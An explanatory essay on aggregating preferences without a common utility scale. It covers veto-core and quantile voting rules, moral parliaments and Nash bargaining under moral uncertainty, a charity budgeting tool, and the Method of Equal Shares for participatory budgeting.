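Under approval voting, a voter approves every policy that ranks at or above some threshold, and the policy with the most approvals wins. A threshold of 1 gives plurality voting, in which voters approve only their favourites.

The proportional veto core, which Moulin proposed in 1981, lets every group of voters veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the votes. For example, a group with 60% of the votes blocks a policy if there is a set of slightly more than 40% of the policies that all its members prefer to it. The core consists of the policies that no group blocks. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), researchers have also applied the idea to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

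The algorithm finds a policy in the core by having the n voters take turns removing the part of the remaining polytope they like least. Each voter removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. The algorithm finds each cut by guessing a minimum return for that voter, estimating the volume below it, and adjusting the guess until the volume is right. It then picks the policy with the highest sum of returns from the small region that remains.

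No group can block a policy in this sliver. Suppose everyone in a group with a share s of the votes prefers every policy in some set to a policy in the sliver. They cut the policies they like least first, and the sliver survived, so none of them cut into the set they prefer. Their cuts take up about s of the volume, which leaves at most about 1 − s for that set, too little to block the policy.

In the example, A removes the third of the triangle nearest z, B removes the third nearest x, and C removes almost all of the rest. The algorithm ends at about 25% x and 75% y. Five of the six possible orders give this result, but the order C, A, B gives about 9% x and 91% y. Pure x is never in the core, because B alone can veto it.

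Quantile fairness is the goal of making the lowest rank as high as possible. Babichenko and colleagues introduced it for dividing indivisible goods. For any proposed minimum rank, a computer can work out the return each voter needs and check with a linear program whether some policy gives everyone that much. The max-quantile rule searches for the highest minimum rank that passes this check.

C's utility is always 10 minus B's, so their preferences are opposite and their ranks always add up to 1. The highest possible minimum rank is therefore 0.5. If a mixture picks x with probability a and y otherwise, B's rank is 0.6(1 − a)², which equals 0.5 when a is about 0.087. Of the mixtures that give B and C a rank of 0.5 each, this one is best for A.

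| Rule | Result | Rank for A | Rank for B | Rank for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volumetric Borda | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Veto core, order A, B, C | 25% x, 75% y | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Max-quantile | 9% x, 91% y | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### The 1/e guarantee

However many voters there are and whatever they want, some policy ranks at 1/e (about 0.37) or higher for all of them. This follows from Branko Grünbaum's 1960 theorem, which Fradelizi, Gavalakis and Rapaport (2026) state in *Entropic analogues of Grünbaum's inequality*. If a flat cut goes through the centre of mass of a convex body, each side has at least 1/e of the volume. The policies that a voter ranks equal to the one at the polytope's centre of mass form such a cut. Each voter therefore prefers the central policy to at least 1/e of the others, measured by volume.

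The exact guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), where ℓ is the number of states times the number of actions. For one state and three actions this is 4/9, and it falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows. Alamdari and colleagues argue that no higher guarantee is possible, and their argument works for a case with one state in which each voter wants to avoid a different action. With three such voters, an equal mixture is the best compromise, and it ranks at exactly 4/9. In their own example, each voter wants a different action, and they measure the wrong side of the cut. An equal mixture for three of those voters ranks at 5/9 for everyone, which is above the supposed limit.

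The central policy does not depend on the voters' preferences, so the guarantee is only a lower bound, and the max-quantile rule often does much better. The policy that rule chooses also has a decent Borda score. If every voter ranks it at quantile q or higher, its total is at least q times the number of voters, and no policy's total can exceed the number of voters.

### What is hard to compute

The veto core and the max-quantile rule are manageable to compute because both need only linear programs and estimates of volume, for which fast randomised methods exist. Approval voting is easy for thresholds up to 1/e, since there is always a policy that everyone approves. Above 7/8 it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proofs do not cover thresholds between these two values.

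The policy that wins a plurality vote is hard to find, even approximately. Voters can be represented as points in a network, with some pairs linked. For each link, the robot has one state in which it must choose between the two linked voters, and each voter wants to be chosen at all of their own links. Two linked voters can't both get their favourite policy, so the most popular policy satisfies the largest set of voters with no links among them. Finding that set is known to be hard, even approximately.

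Alamdari and colleagues suspect that optimising the volumetric Borda count is also NP-hard, but this is an open question. The rank a voter gives a policy rises with the policy's return along an S-shaped curve. If the best policy lies on the upper, flattening part of the curve for every voter, ordinary convex optimisation will find it. For other cases, Alamdari and colleagues use integer programming, which gives approximate answers and can be slow.

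### Monitoring warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or in an incident, so the five together have 243 possible states. Monitoring a warehouse returns it to normal, and otherwise it moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Voters lose 1 whenever the inspector monitors anything, and much more for an unmonitored incident in a warehouse they care about. The basic penalty for an incident is between 100 and 250, depending on the warehouse, and is multiplied by a random factor for each voter. This factor ranges from 0.25 to the number of voters, so with five voters, one voter's penalties can be scaled 20 times as high as another's.

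In one scenario, five voters each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten voters each care about a random set of warehouses. The table shows averages over ten random versions of each scenario. The Gini index and Nash welfare are both calculated from returns rescaled so that each voter's worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. The Gini index is 0 when everyone's return is the same and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better.

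| Rule | Gini, 5 voters | Nash welfare, 5 voters | Gini, 10 voters | Nash welfare, 10 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest sum of returns (utilitarian) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum return (egalitarian) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Volumetric Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
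| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The utilitarian rule almost ignores one voter, which is why its Nash welfare is so low with five voters. The max-quantile rule has the lowest inequality in both scenarios. With ten voters its Nash welfare is 0.033 lower than Borda's. This difference is somewhat larger than the standard error of either figure (0.023 and 0.026) but may still be due to chance.

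The random factors probably explain most of the gap between the utilitarian rule and the rank-based ones. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used returns that still contained these factors, while both measures of success removed them. The comparison omits relative utilitarianism, which sums returns after range normalisation. That rule is equally unaffected by the factors and needs no volumes. The results are good evidence that ignoring differences in scale leads to worse outcomes, but they don't show that using volumes works better than range normalisation.

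With ten voters, each rule took less than ten minutes to run. Drawing the 500,000 random policies used to estimate the ranks took up to two hours for each version of the problem. Alamdari and colleagues say they would need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of voters, states and actions. They also expect that voters could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Misreporting is harder when rewards are inferred from behaviour, because voters would have to act against their own preferences.

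### Where a scale comes back in

The ranks are scale-invariant, but they depend on how we describe the robot's options. Suppose the robot can do z with either its left or its right arm, and nobody cares which. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron with two corners for z, so a random policy does z half the time on average instead of a third. The ranks of y change from 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.84, 0.36 and 0.64. The max-quantile policy changes from 9% x and 91% y to 82% y and 18% z, which is better for B.

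Even if everyone agrees on the list of actions, there is more than one natural way to measure the space of policies. For a voter who wants the delivery robot to stay at the depot, the policy of leaving half the time ranks at 1/3 if we draw the frequency of leaving evenly from its possible range, but at 1/2 if we draw the probability of leaving evenly from 0 to 1. Alamdari and colleagues use frequencies because these make returns linear. That simplifies the mathematics but gives the voters no reason to accept the resulting ranks. MacAskill and colleagues must make a similar choice for the measure over options they use with moral theories.

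Breaking ties can also require comparing returns across voters. Many policies can share the highest number of approvals or the same minimum rank, and Alamdari and colleagues choose among them by the sum of returns. This ensures a Pareto efficient result, but the sum depends on how each voter's returns are scaled. With an approval threshold of 0.8, A and C both approve some policies, but B approves none of those. The tied policies range from pure x to a mixture of 42% x and 58% y. Pure x has the highest sum if all three voters' returns run from 0 to 1, but the mixture does if B's returns count double.

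The paper's setup normalises returns to between 0 and 1, so the whole procedure is still scale-invariant. But this normalisation sets w to 1 by convention whenever there is a tie. Breaking ties by raising the second-lowest rank, then the third-lowest, and so on would avoid adding returns, although it would still depend on the measure.

### Later work on what to count

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) look for a statement that a divided group can accept. They apply the veto core to all the statements a language model might write, and they make the choice of measure explicit by weighting each statement by the probability that the model writes it. They sample some statements, then repeatedly pick a random voter to strike out their least favourite until only one is left. The number of statements they need depends on how much error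 they allow, not on the number of voters.

They also show that equal volume can be a bad choice. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 of 100 voters like only 0 while the last likes only 1. These two options have no volume, so a volumetric Borda count gives them no weight and the voters may veto both. One remedy is to weight each option by its average utility, after scaling each voter's utilities to add up to 1. A group then needs more members to veto an option with a higher total utility. This works in the example, but it reintroduces utilities, on a scale much like Leicht's fixed sums.

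In their main experiment, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini simulate 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each of them on six political topics, and rank the statements. Each voting rule received only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. The researchers then measured the largest margin by which any group among all 100 could still block the winner. For abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a veto rule, 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.0865 for plurality. The veto rule's success is unsurprising because the test measures what that rule is designed to achieve. More surprisingly, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, which scored 0.0609.

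The veto core can leave only an option that every voter finds unacceptable, even when it is clear how to count the options. Suppose there are ten voters and eleven options. Each of the first ten options is a different voter's least favourite, and everyone ranks the eleventh second to last. Each voter can veto one option, so only the eleventh survives. If voters accept all but their bottom two options, nobody accepts the eleventh, but nine voters accept each of the vetoed options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. They ask voters which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them, and in their preferred version, a group's power to block an option depends on how many voters accept it.

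Other researchers use the Markov decision process without the volumes. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) uses occupancy measures to minimise a social cost calculated from individuals' costs, so whoever designs the cost function has to decide how to compare one person's costs with another's. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, treat writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A language model represents each voter, and a statement's utility for a voter is the probability that their model would write it. Blair and Larson choose a lottery over statements that maximises the product of the voters' expected utilities.

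Multiplying one voter's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which lottery has the highest product, so the voters' utilities don't need a common scale. Adding a constant can change it, but here zero has a meaning: it represents a statement that the voter's model would never write. The lottery also protects groups, because a group with a share s of the voters could not use a share s of the probability to make any member better off without making another member worse off. In a small test with 81 possible statements, Blair and Larson confirmed that no group could improve on this lottery, however polarised the voters were. Their method must list every statement it considers, and the number of statements grows exponentially with their length.

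## The moral parliament

All the methods so far use a rule to turn the agents' collected preferences into a decision. The agents could also negotiate. An agent that cares little about one question can give way on it in return for support on another, and it only has to weigh its own gains against its own losses. *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed this for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The decision-maker imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker does what they decide.

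In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament mostly lets this person live selfishly, but the utilitarian delegates give up their influence on everything else to win the issue that matters most to them. The person therefore gives part of their income to research on existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity's future. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with the philosopher Toby Ord, described it as a metaphor that seemed roughly right.

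### Why the delegates believe in a lottery

If the option with the most votes wins, a theory's delegates never have to bargain when they hold 51% of the seats. Bostrom and Ord therefore keep that rule but have the delegates believe that a proportional lottery will decide, so that an option with 30% of the votes would have a 30% chance of being chosen.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) explains how believing that a lottery decides each vote leads delegates to compromise. In a lottery, every vote shifts the odds by the same amount, so a 10% minority has a 10% chance of getting its way. The other 90% would like to remove that risk, so they have a reason to offer the minority something it likes almost as much. The parliament doesn't actually hold a lottery, because one would sometimes select an option that nearly everyone rejects. Members of a real parliament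 would soon notice that there was no lottery, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

Suppose each of the three AI systems has one delegate. Under majority rule, A and C would outvote B and choose x. In a lottery where each votes for its favourite, x has a 2/3 chance and z has a 1/3 chance. The table shows what this lottery and some alternatives are worth to each system.

| | A | B | C |
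| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each votes for its favourite | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| All vote for a mixture of 4/9 x and 5/9 y | 7.78 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| A and B vote for y, C votes for x | 7.33 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| y for certain | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

The mixture of x and y is better for A than the original lottery and no worse for B and C, so there is room to bargain. A can share the gain with B by agreeing that both vote for y. C loses from this deal but can't break it up, because returning to x would give A only 6.67, and B's and C's utilities always add up to 10, so any utility C offers B reduces C's own.

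The parliament then chooses y by two votes to one, and nobody has compared A's utilities with B's. But A gets 6, less than it expected from either the deal or the original lottery. If A had known the real rule, it would have voted for x with C and got 10. The false belief protects B but harms A. A deal that benefits both parties in the lottery can leave one of them worse off under the rule the parliament actually uses.

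### When there is nothing to trade

The parliament avoids two problems with rival methods. Unlike My Favourite Theory, it doesn't depend on how we count theories, because dividing one theory into ten doesn't change the delegates or how they vote. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a very improbable theory determine the choice if, for example, killing an insect is as bad as killing a person under that theory. In the parliament, a theory's votes depend only on the credence in it, not on how much is at stake under it.

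The drawback is that high stakes may have no effect. A LessWrong thread, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, describes someone who has only one decision left to make, perhaps on their deathbed. The first option is vastly worse than the second under one theory, but slightly better under another theory that is a little more probable. The delegates have nothing else to trade, so the first option wins. One commenter suggests adding dummy motions that the delegates believe are real, and another would have them negotiate before they know which decisions will come up.

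Newberry and Ord's own example has a similar difficulty. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in a utilitarian theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a view that forbids pork. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it. However, 70 of the 100 delegates prefer the linguine to the curry, 20 are indifferent and only 10 prefer the curry. The 40 human-centred delegates rank the curry last, so they have no reason to vote for it unless they get something in return on another issue. A deal on the linguine seems at least as likely.

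They also argue that the parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum would miss. Suppose one theory values two options at 10 and 1, the other values them at 1 and 10, and both value a third option at 5. No weights give the third option the highest sum. But if the delegates judge lotteries by their expected value, they won't agree on the third option either. A lottery between the first two options, weighted by credence, is worth 5.5 to both theories if their credences are equal, and more than 5 to at least one of them otherwise. Any compromise that both sides accept must be one that some weighted sum could also have chosen.

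### The Nash product

These examples leave open which of several possible deals the delegates would make. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer for bargaining in general. His model includes the agents' utilities for every available result, including all mixtures, and a disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree. He required four things of the outcome:

- Efficiency: the result is Pareto efficient.
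- Symmetry: if the agents are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if results that the agents wouldn't have chosen become unavailable and the disagreement point stays the same, their choice stays the same. (This is a different condition from Arrow's, despite the name.)

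Only one rule meets all four conditions. Among the results that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, it selects the one with the highest Nash product,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) … (uₙ − dₙ),

where uᵢ is agent i's utility from the result and dᵢ its utility from disagreement.

For two agents, scale invariance lets us set both disagreement utilities to 0 and choose units in which the result with the highest product of utilities gives each agent 1. No available result can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a result into (1, 1) would increase the product. We can therefore enlarge the set of results to a symmetric one whose sums are still at most 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the choice from the larger set is (1, 1), and by independence, removing the extra results doesn't change that choice.

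Suppose disagreement gives A, B and C each 0, the utility of their worst option. The product is then 0 for x, because B gets 0, and 144 for y. The highest product is about 176, from a mixture of roughly 35% x and 65% y, which gives A 7.38, B 3.92 and C 6.08. Doubling B's utilities doubles all these products, so the same mixture still has the highest. Adding 10 to A's utilities also adds 10 to what A gets from disagreement, so A's gains over disagreement stay the same.

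Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this to moral theories by raising each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ · (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ · … · (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

Splitting a theory into two identical ones has no effect, because their powers add up to the original theory's power. The formula is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Raising a theory's gain from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as raising it from 10 to 20, which favours results that give every theory something.

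If one theory values three options at 1, 0.7 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.7 and 1, the middle option wins whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. If there are only two options and disagreement gives each theory its worst one, the result is always a lottery in proportion to credence. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, applies this to someone with 90% credence that eating meat is slightly better than not eating it and 10% that it is seriously wrong. She uses the proportional lottery as the disagreement point and gets the same result. The person eats meat with 90% probability, and as in the deathbed case, this doesn't depend on how wrong it might be.

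The Nash product also supports splitting donations. Suppose James is unsure whether human poverty or animal suffering matters more, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, he should give everything to one cause unless the two are tied. Maximising the Nash product instead divides the money in proportion to his credences, at least if each theory's worst option is the disagreement point. Many people would find this attractive, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash product is just as high if James draws lots and gives the whole sum to the winner. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery, and count this against the method.

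### What happens if the delegates fail to agree

In a wage dispute, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories have no comparable fallback, so the decision-maker has to choose a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving every theory its worst option, holding the proportional lottery, or using an outside standard such as doing nothing.

What happens if the systems disagree can determine the outcome. If disagreement gave B 3 instead of 0, the share of x in the three systems' mixture would fall from 35% to about 2%. If disagreement led to z, B's favourite, B would refuse anything else and get z.

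The proportional lottery seems the natural disagreement point, since it is what the delegates expect if they make no deals. But B and C can't both gain from moving away from it, so every result they would both accept has a Nash product of zero. The product therefore doesn't rank the mixture of 4/9 x and 5/9 y above the lottery, although the mixture is better for A and no worse for B or C. We would need an extra rule, such as maximising A's gain while leaving B and C as well off as they were. Greaves notes that the product also becomes useless if the decision-maker has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally, because the gain for that theory is always zero.

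Giving every theory its worst option has a different problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The last two columns show the product of the gains for two disagreement points.

| Grant | All animals | Humans only | Product if the worst efficient options count | Product if the worst of all options count |
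| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fighting a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Neither theory favors funding the rat experiments. But if that option counts towards the disagreement point, disagreement is so bad by the animal-friendly theory's standards that the theory loses most of its bargaining power. With equal credences, the grant then goes to cash transfers instead of fighting the disease. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest considering only the Pareto efficient options, so that the rat experiments don't affect the outcome.

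A bad enough disagreement point can bring fanaticism back. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that values two options at 1 and 0, and 1% in a theory that values them at 0 and 1. If disagreement is worth −100 to the probable theory and 0 to the improbable one, the Nash product selects the improbable theory's favourite. The probable theory gains at least 100 over disagreement from either option, so raising its gain from 100 to 101 barely changes the product.

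Commenters in the LessWrong thread also discussed whether credences should affect the disagreement point, the exponents in the formula, or both. In a later comment quoted in the thread, Bostrom says that delegates shouldn't use blackmail, though he hadn't fully defined it. He also hadn't specified who sets the parliament's agenda.

In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness after normalising the theories' scales, for example by variance. In the journal version (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), they said it was an open question which method was better.

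### How much to decide at once

The result also depends on how we divide a person's choices into decisions. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also spend a budget on either reducing extinction risk or helping local homeless people. She has 50% credence each in utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which value the combinations as follows.

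| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The money matters most under utilitarianism, and the killing matters most under common-sense morality. If the parliament decides both questions together, it follows utilitarianism on the money and common-sense morality on the killing, and the result is worth 9 under each theory. If it decides them separately, each decision has only two options, so under this method Jenny tosses a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories.

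The same thing happens over time. If the parliament votes on each decision as it arises, delegates can't give way on a minor matter this year in return for support on a vital one next year. The person may then make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series they could have made. A single parliament for the person's whole life would avoid this, but nobody could foresee all the options. It would also have to plan for changes in the person's moral beliefs, since a theory whose delegates gave way early might have lost most of its credence by the time they were due support in return.

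Newberry and Ord settle for convening the parliament on decisions where it seems appropriate, such as those with clear options and real moral stakes. They accept that separate votes can also produce cycles, and regard this as almost unavoidable for a method that resists fanaticism. They rely on Nick Beckstead's result that every way of handling uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or prone to inconsistent choices between pairs of options.

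### Whether people prefer sums or products

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's ideas of a good compromise are closer to the highest sum of the groups' benefits or the highest product. Participants in the United States read about three equally large groups and chose the best compromise from three health proposals, which would, for example, shorten waiting times or make medical visits cheaper. In one case, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another would save each of them $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201.

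Some participants saw a chart that showed each proposal's sum as an area, a chart that showed its product as a volume, or both. When the two rules disagreed, 54% of the answers given without charts matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product, and participants still preferred the product when they saw only the chart of the sum. They also preferred the product to maximin and to sums with a penalty for inequality.

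The answers without charts are less reliable. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of these answers matched it, not far above the 33% we would expect from guessing. At least 64% of the answers with charts matched it.

A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 favoured the product even more strongly than people did when the rules disagreed. But in the cases described here where the rules agreed, it did better than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Those cases should have been easy for a model with a humanlike understanding of compromise. The result is weak evidence about current models.

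The study is good evidence that many people want compromises to include everyone. It is weaker evidence about agents without a common scale, because participants could see every group's gain in the same unit, whether dollars, minutes or years. Moore and colleagues also found that the two rules disagreed in only 0.7% to 1.5% of cases in three existing datasets about values and moral judgements, going by the published counts.

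### Dividing a charity budget

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool, a website that divides a budget between projects. Its delegates represent worldviews, which are sets of judgements about what matters and how much risk to accept. To score a project under a worldview, the tool estimates the project's benefits, multiplies each type of benefit by its weight in that worldview, and adjusts for the chance that the project fails or does much better than expected.

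In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities imagined a charity that must divide its money between farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Some worldviews use Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much each animal's welfare matters. Others use much lower estimates based on features of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons. The last two columns show these estimates multiplied by the number of animals helped.

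| | Animals helped per $1 million | Own weight | Neural weight | Score with own weights | Score with neural weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chickens | 50 million | 0.46 | 0.037 | 23 million | 1.9 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 0.34 | 0.00084 | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 0.00088 | 300 million | 1.3 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 0.2 | 0.00057 | 200 million | 570,000 |

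The tool then allows for the chance that projects fail or that the animals aren't sentient. Once it does, worldviews with the organisation's own weights strongly favour shrimp and insects, and those with neural weights strongly favour chickens. If each worldview has the same number of delegates, the result depends on the method.

| Method | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends its share of the budget as it likes | Money for all four |
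| Nash bargaining | Worldviews bargain, with the Marketplace as the disagreement point | Fish lose their money to the other three |
| Approval voting | Worldviews approve every division that gives them at least 80% of their highest possible utility | Similar to Nash bargaining |
| Borda count | Worldviews rank the four animals, and one gets everything | Shrimp |
| Ranked choice voting | The animal with the fewest first choices drops out until one has a majority | Shrimp |
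| Maximin | The lowest utility of any worldview is as high as possible | Chickens |

Fish have the lowest score under both sets of weights. They get money in the Marketplace only because the tool assumes diminishing returns, which makes it worthwhile to spend a little on everything. All the worldviews can therefore gain by moving that money elsewhere. Maximin probably selects chickens because every score is much lower with neural weights, so the worldviews that use those weights are always the worst off, and maximin selects the option that scores best for them.

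This makes the result depend on the unit. The weights could just as well be relative to a shrimp, with a shrimp's welfare counting as 1 in every worldview, and no worldview's preferences would change. Shrimp would then score 1.5 billion with either set of weights, while chickens would score 115 million with the organisation's own weights and 2.1 billion with neural weights. Ignoring the risk of failure, the lowest score would be 115 million if chickens got everything and 1.5 billion if shrimp did, so maximin would favour shrimp.

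Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool, says that maximin and maximising expected choiceworthiness need a common scale, and that voting arguably doesn't. Under Nash bargaining, rescaling a worldview's utilities doesn't change which division has the highest product, though a footnote in the guide says that the problem of comparing theories also arises there because the method multiplies different worldviews' gains. In the tool's approval voting, doubling a worldview's utilities has no effect, but adding a constant changes which divisions reach 80% of the maximum, so the tool needs a meaningful zero.

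Another demonstration shows how much the choice of scale can affect sums. Rethink Priorities scored four global health charities using the moral weights of the charity evaluator GiveWell, then again with the weight of extra income multiplied by ten. One charity, Heifer International, gives farm animals to poor families and scores very well under the second set of weights. The tool assumes that benefit rises with the square root of the money spent, so a budget based on one set of weights alone would be divided in proportion to the squares of the charities' scores. Heifer would receive 18% of the budget under GiveWell's weights and 74% under the income-focused weights.

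If both worldviews have the same number of delegates, maximising the sum of the published scores gives Heifer 65%. Dividing all the income-focused worldview's scores by ten, which is only a rescaling, reduces this to 35%. The Marketplace gives Heifer 46% in both cases, because each worldview decides only how to spend its own half.

The Marketplace is a realistic fallback for an organisation whose departments have their own budgets. It is less realistic for one person, though *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) also explores giving each theory a share of the person's resources to bargain with.

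Once the budget is divided among worldviews, few deals are left that benefit everyone. Suppose two donors have $100 each. One prefers project A, the other prefers project C, and neither values the other's favourite. If returns are constant, giving all $200 to a compromise project B is better for both only if each considers B more than half as good as their own favourite. Deals are easier when the donations would otherwise cancel out. If one donor supports gun rights and the other gun control, both would do better by giving to Oxfam, even if neither ranks it highly.

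Rethink Priorities expects bets between worldviews to be among the most common deals in real moral bargaining. A worldview that expects rapid progress in AI might accept less money if that progress doesn't happen, in return for more money now. Worldviews could also lend each other money when one has an urgent project and the other can wait. The tool can't model deals that stretch over time, so its results may understate the gains from bargaining.

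## City budgets decided by the Method of Equal Shares

In Rethink Priorities' Moral Marketplace, each worldview spends its own share of a charity's budget. A city could likewise give each resident a share of its budget, but one share wouldn't pay for a playground, so residents who want the same thing need to pool their money. The Method of Equal Shares pools it for them. Cities use it for participatory budgeting, in which residents propose public projects and vote on them.

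Most cities use a simpler rule. Residents vote for the projects they like, and the city funds those with the most votes until the money runs out. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, show how this can go wrong in Circleville, a fictional city with 400,000 residents and a budget of $400,000. Everyone votes only for projects in their own district. Northside is the largest of the four districts, with 120,000 people, so its projects get the most votes. Two of them use up the whole budget, leaving the other 280,000 residents with nothing.

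Many cities avoid this by giving each district its own budget and its own vote. But then a project on the boundary between two districts can get votes from only one of them, and groups that live all over the city, such as cyclists or parents, can't vote together.

### How Equal Shares works

Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, introduced the method for electing committees, under the provisional name Rule X. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, extended it to projects with different costs. With approval ballots, on which voters mark the projects they support, it works like this:

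1. Every voter gets an equal part of the budget as virtual money, which can only go to projects they approve.
2. For each project, the method divides the cost as equally as possible among its supporters. Supporters who can't afford an equal part pay whatever they have left, and the others cover the rest. If all the supporters together have too little, the project drops out.
3. The method funds the project whose highest payment per supporter is the smallest, and deducts the payments.
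4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no remaining project is affordable.

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100, and each project costs 20. Six of them approve the same five projects, and the other four all approve two other projects. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes, so the majority's five projects take the entire budget.

Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with 10. Supporters pay 3.33 each for a majority project and 5 each for a minority project, so the method funds the majority's projects first. After three of them, the six majority voters have spent all of their 60. The other four voters still have 40, which pays for both of their projects. The three-to-two split matches the groups' shares of the vote.

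When costs vary a lot, choosing projects by the lowest payment per supporter strongly favours cheap ones. In 2019 the 16th arrondissement of Paris funded a €560,000 refurbishment of a sports facility, which received 775 votes, and a €3,000 school project, which received 670. The refurbishment cost €723 per supporter and the school project €4.48. Peters and colleagues therefore advised cities to treat a voter's benefit from an approved project as equal to the project's cost.

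The method then selects projects by votes instead of payments. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide on the method's website, describes how it funds the project with the highest effective vote count. This count leaves out supporters who have no money left and counts those who can pay only half of an equal part as half a vote. In the guide's example, eleven voters share €1,100. Seven want a bike path for €700, and six of those seven also want an outdoor gym for €400. The usual rule funds both, which leaves the other four voters with nothing. Equal Shares funds the bike path, then a playground and a children's library that the other four want. The original version would fund the gym first, at €67 per supporter, and could then never fund the bike path, which needs €100 from each supporter.

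### Equal money and equal satisfaction

Giving everyone the same amount of money doesn't make everyone equally satisfied. In an example from Peters and Skowron, six voters share a budget that pays for twelve projects of equal cost. The first three voters all approve the same three projects, and each also approves one that nobody else does. The other three voters each approve three projects that nobody else does.

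Each voter has enough money for two projects. The first three voters share the cost of their common projects, which uses half their money, and then buy their individual ones. They get four approved projects each, while the other voters get two each. A rule that Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895 gives every voter three. It counts a voter's first approved project as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and maximises the total over all voters.

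Peters and Skowron describe the choice between Equal Shares and Thiele's rule as one between equal power and equal welfare. I think equal power is easier to defend when there is no common scale for voters' satisfaction. Equalising welfare requires deciding when two voters are equally satisfied, and Thiele's rule decides this by assuming that an approved project is worth the same to everyone. Equal Shares only requires that voters start with the same amount of money.

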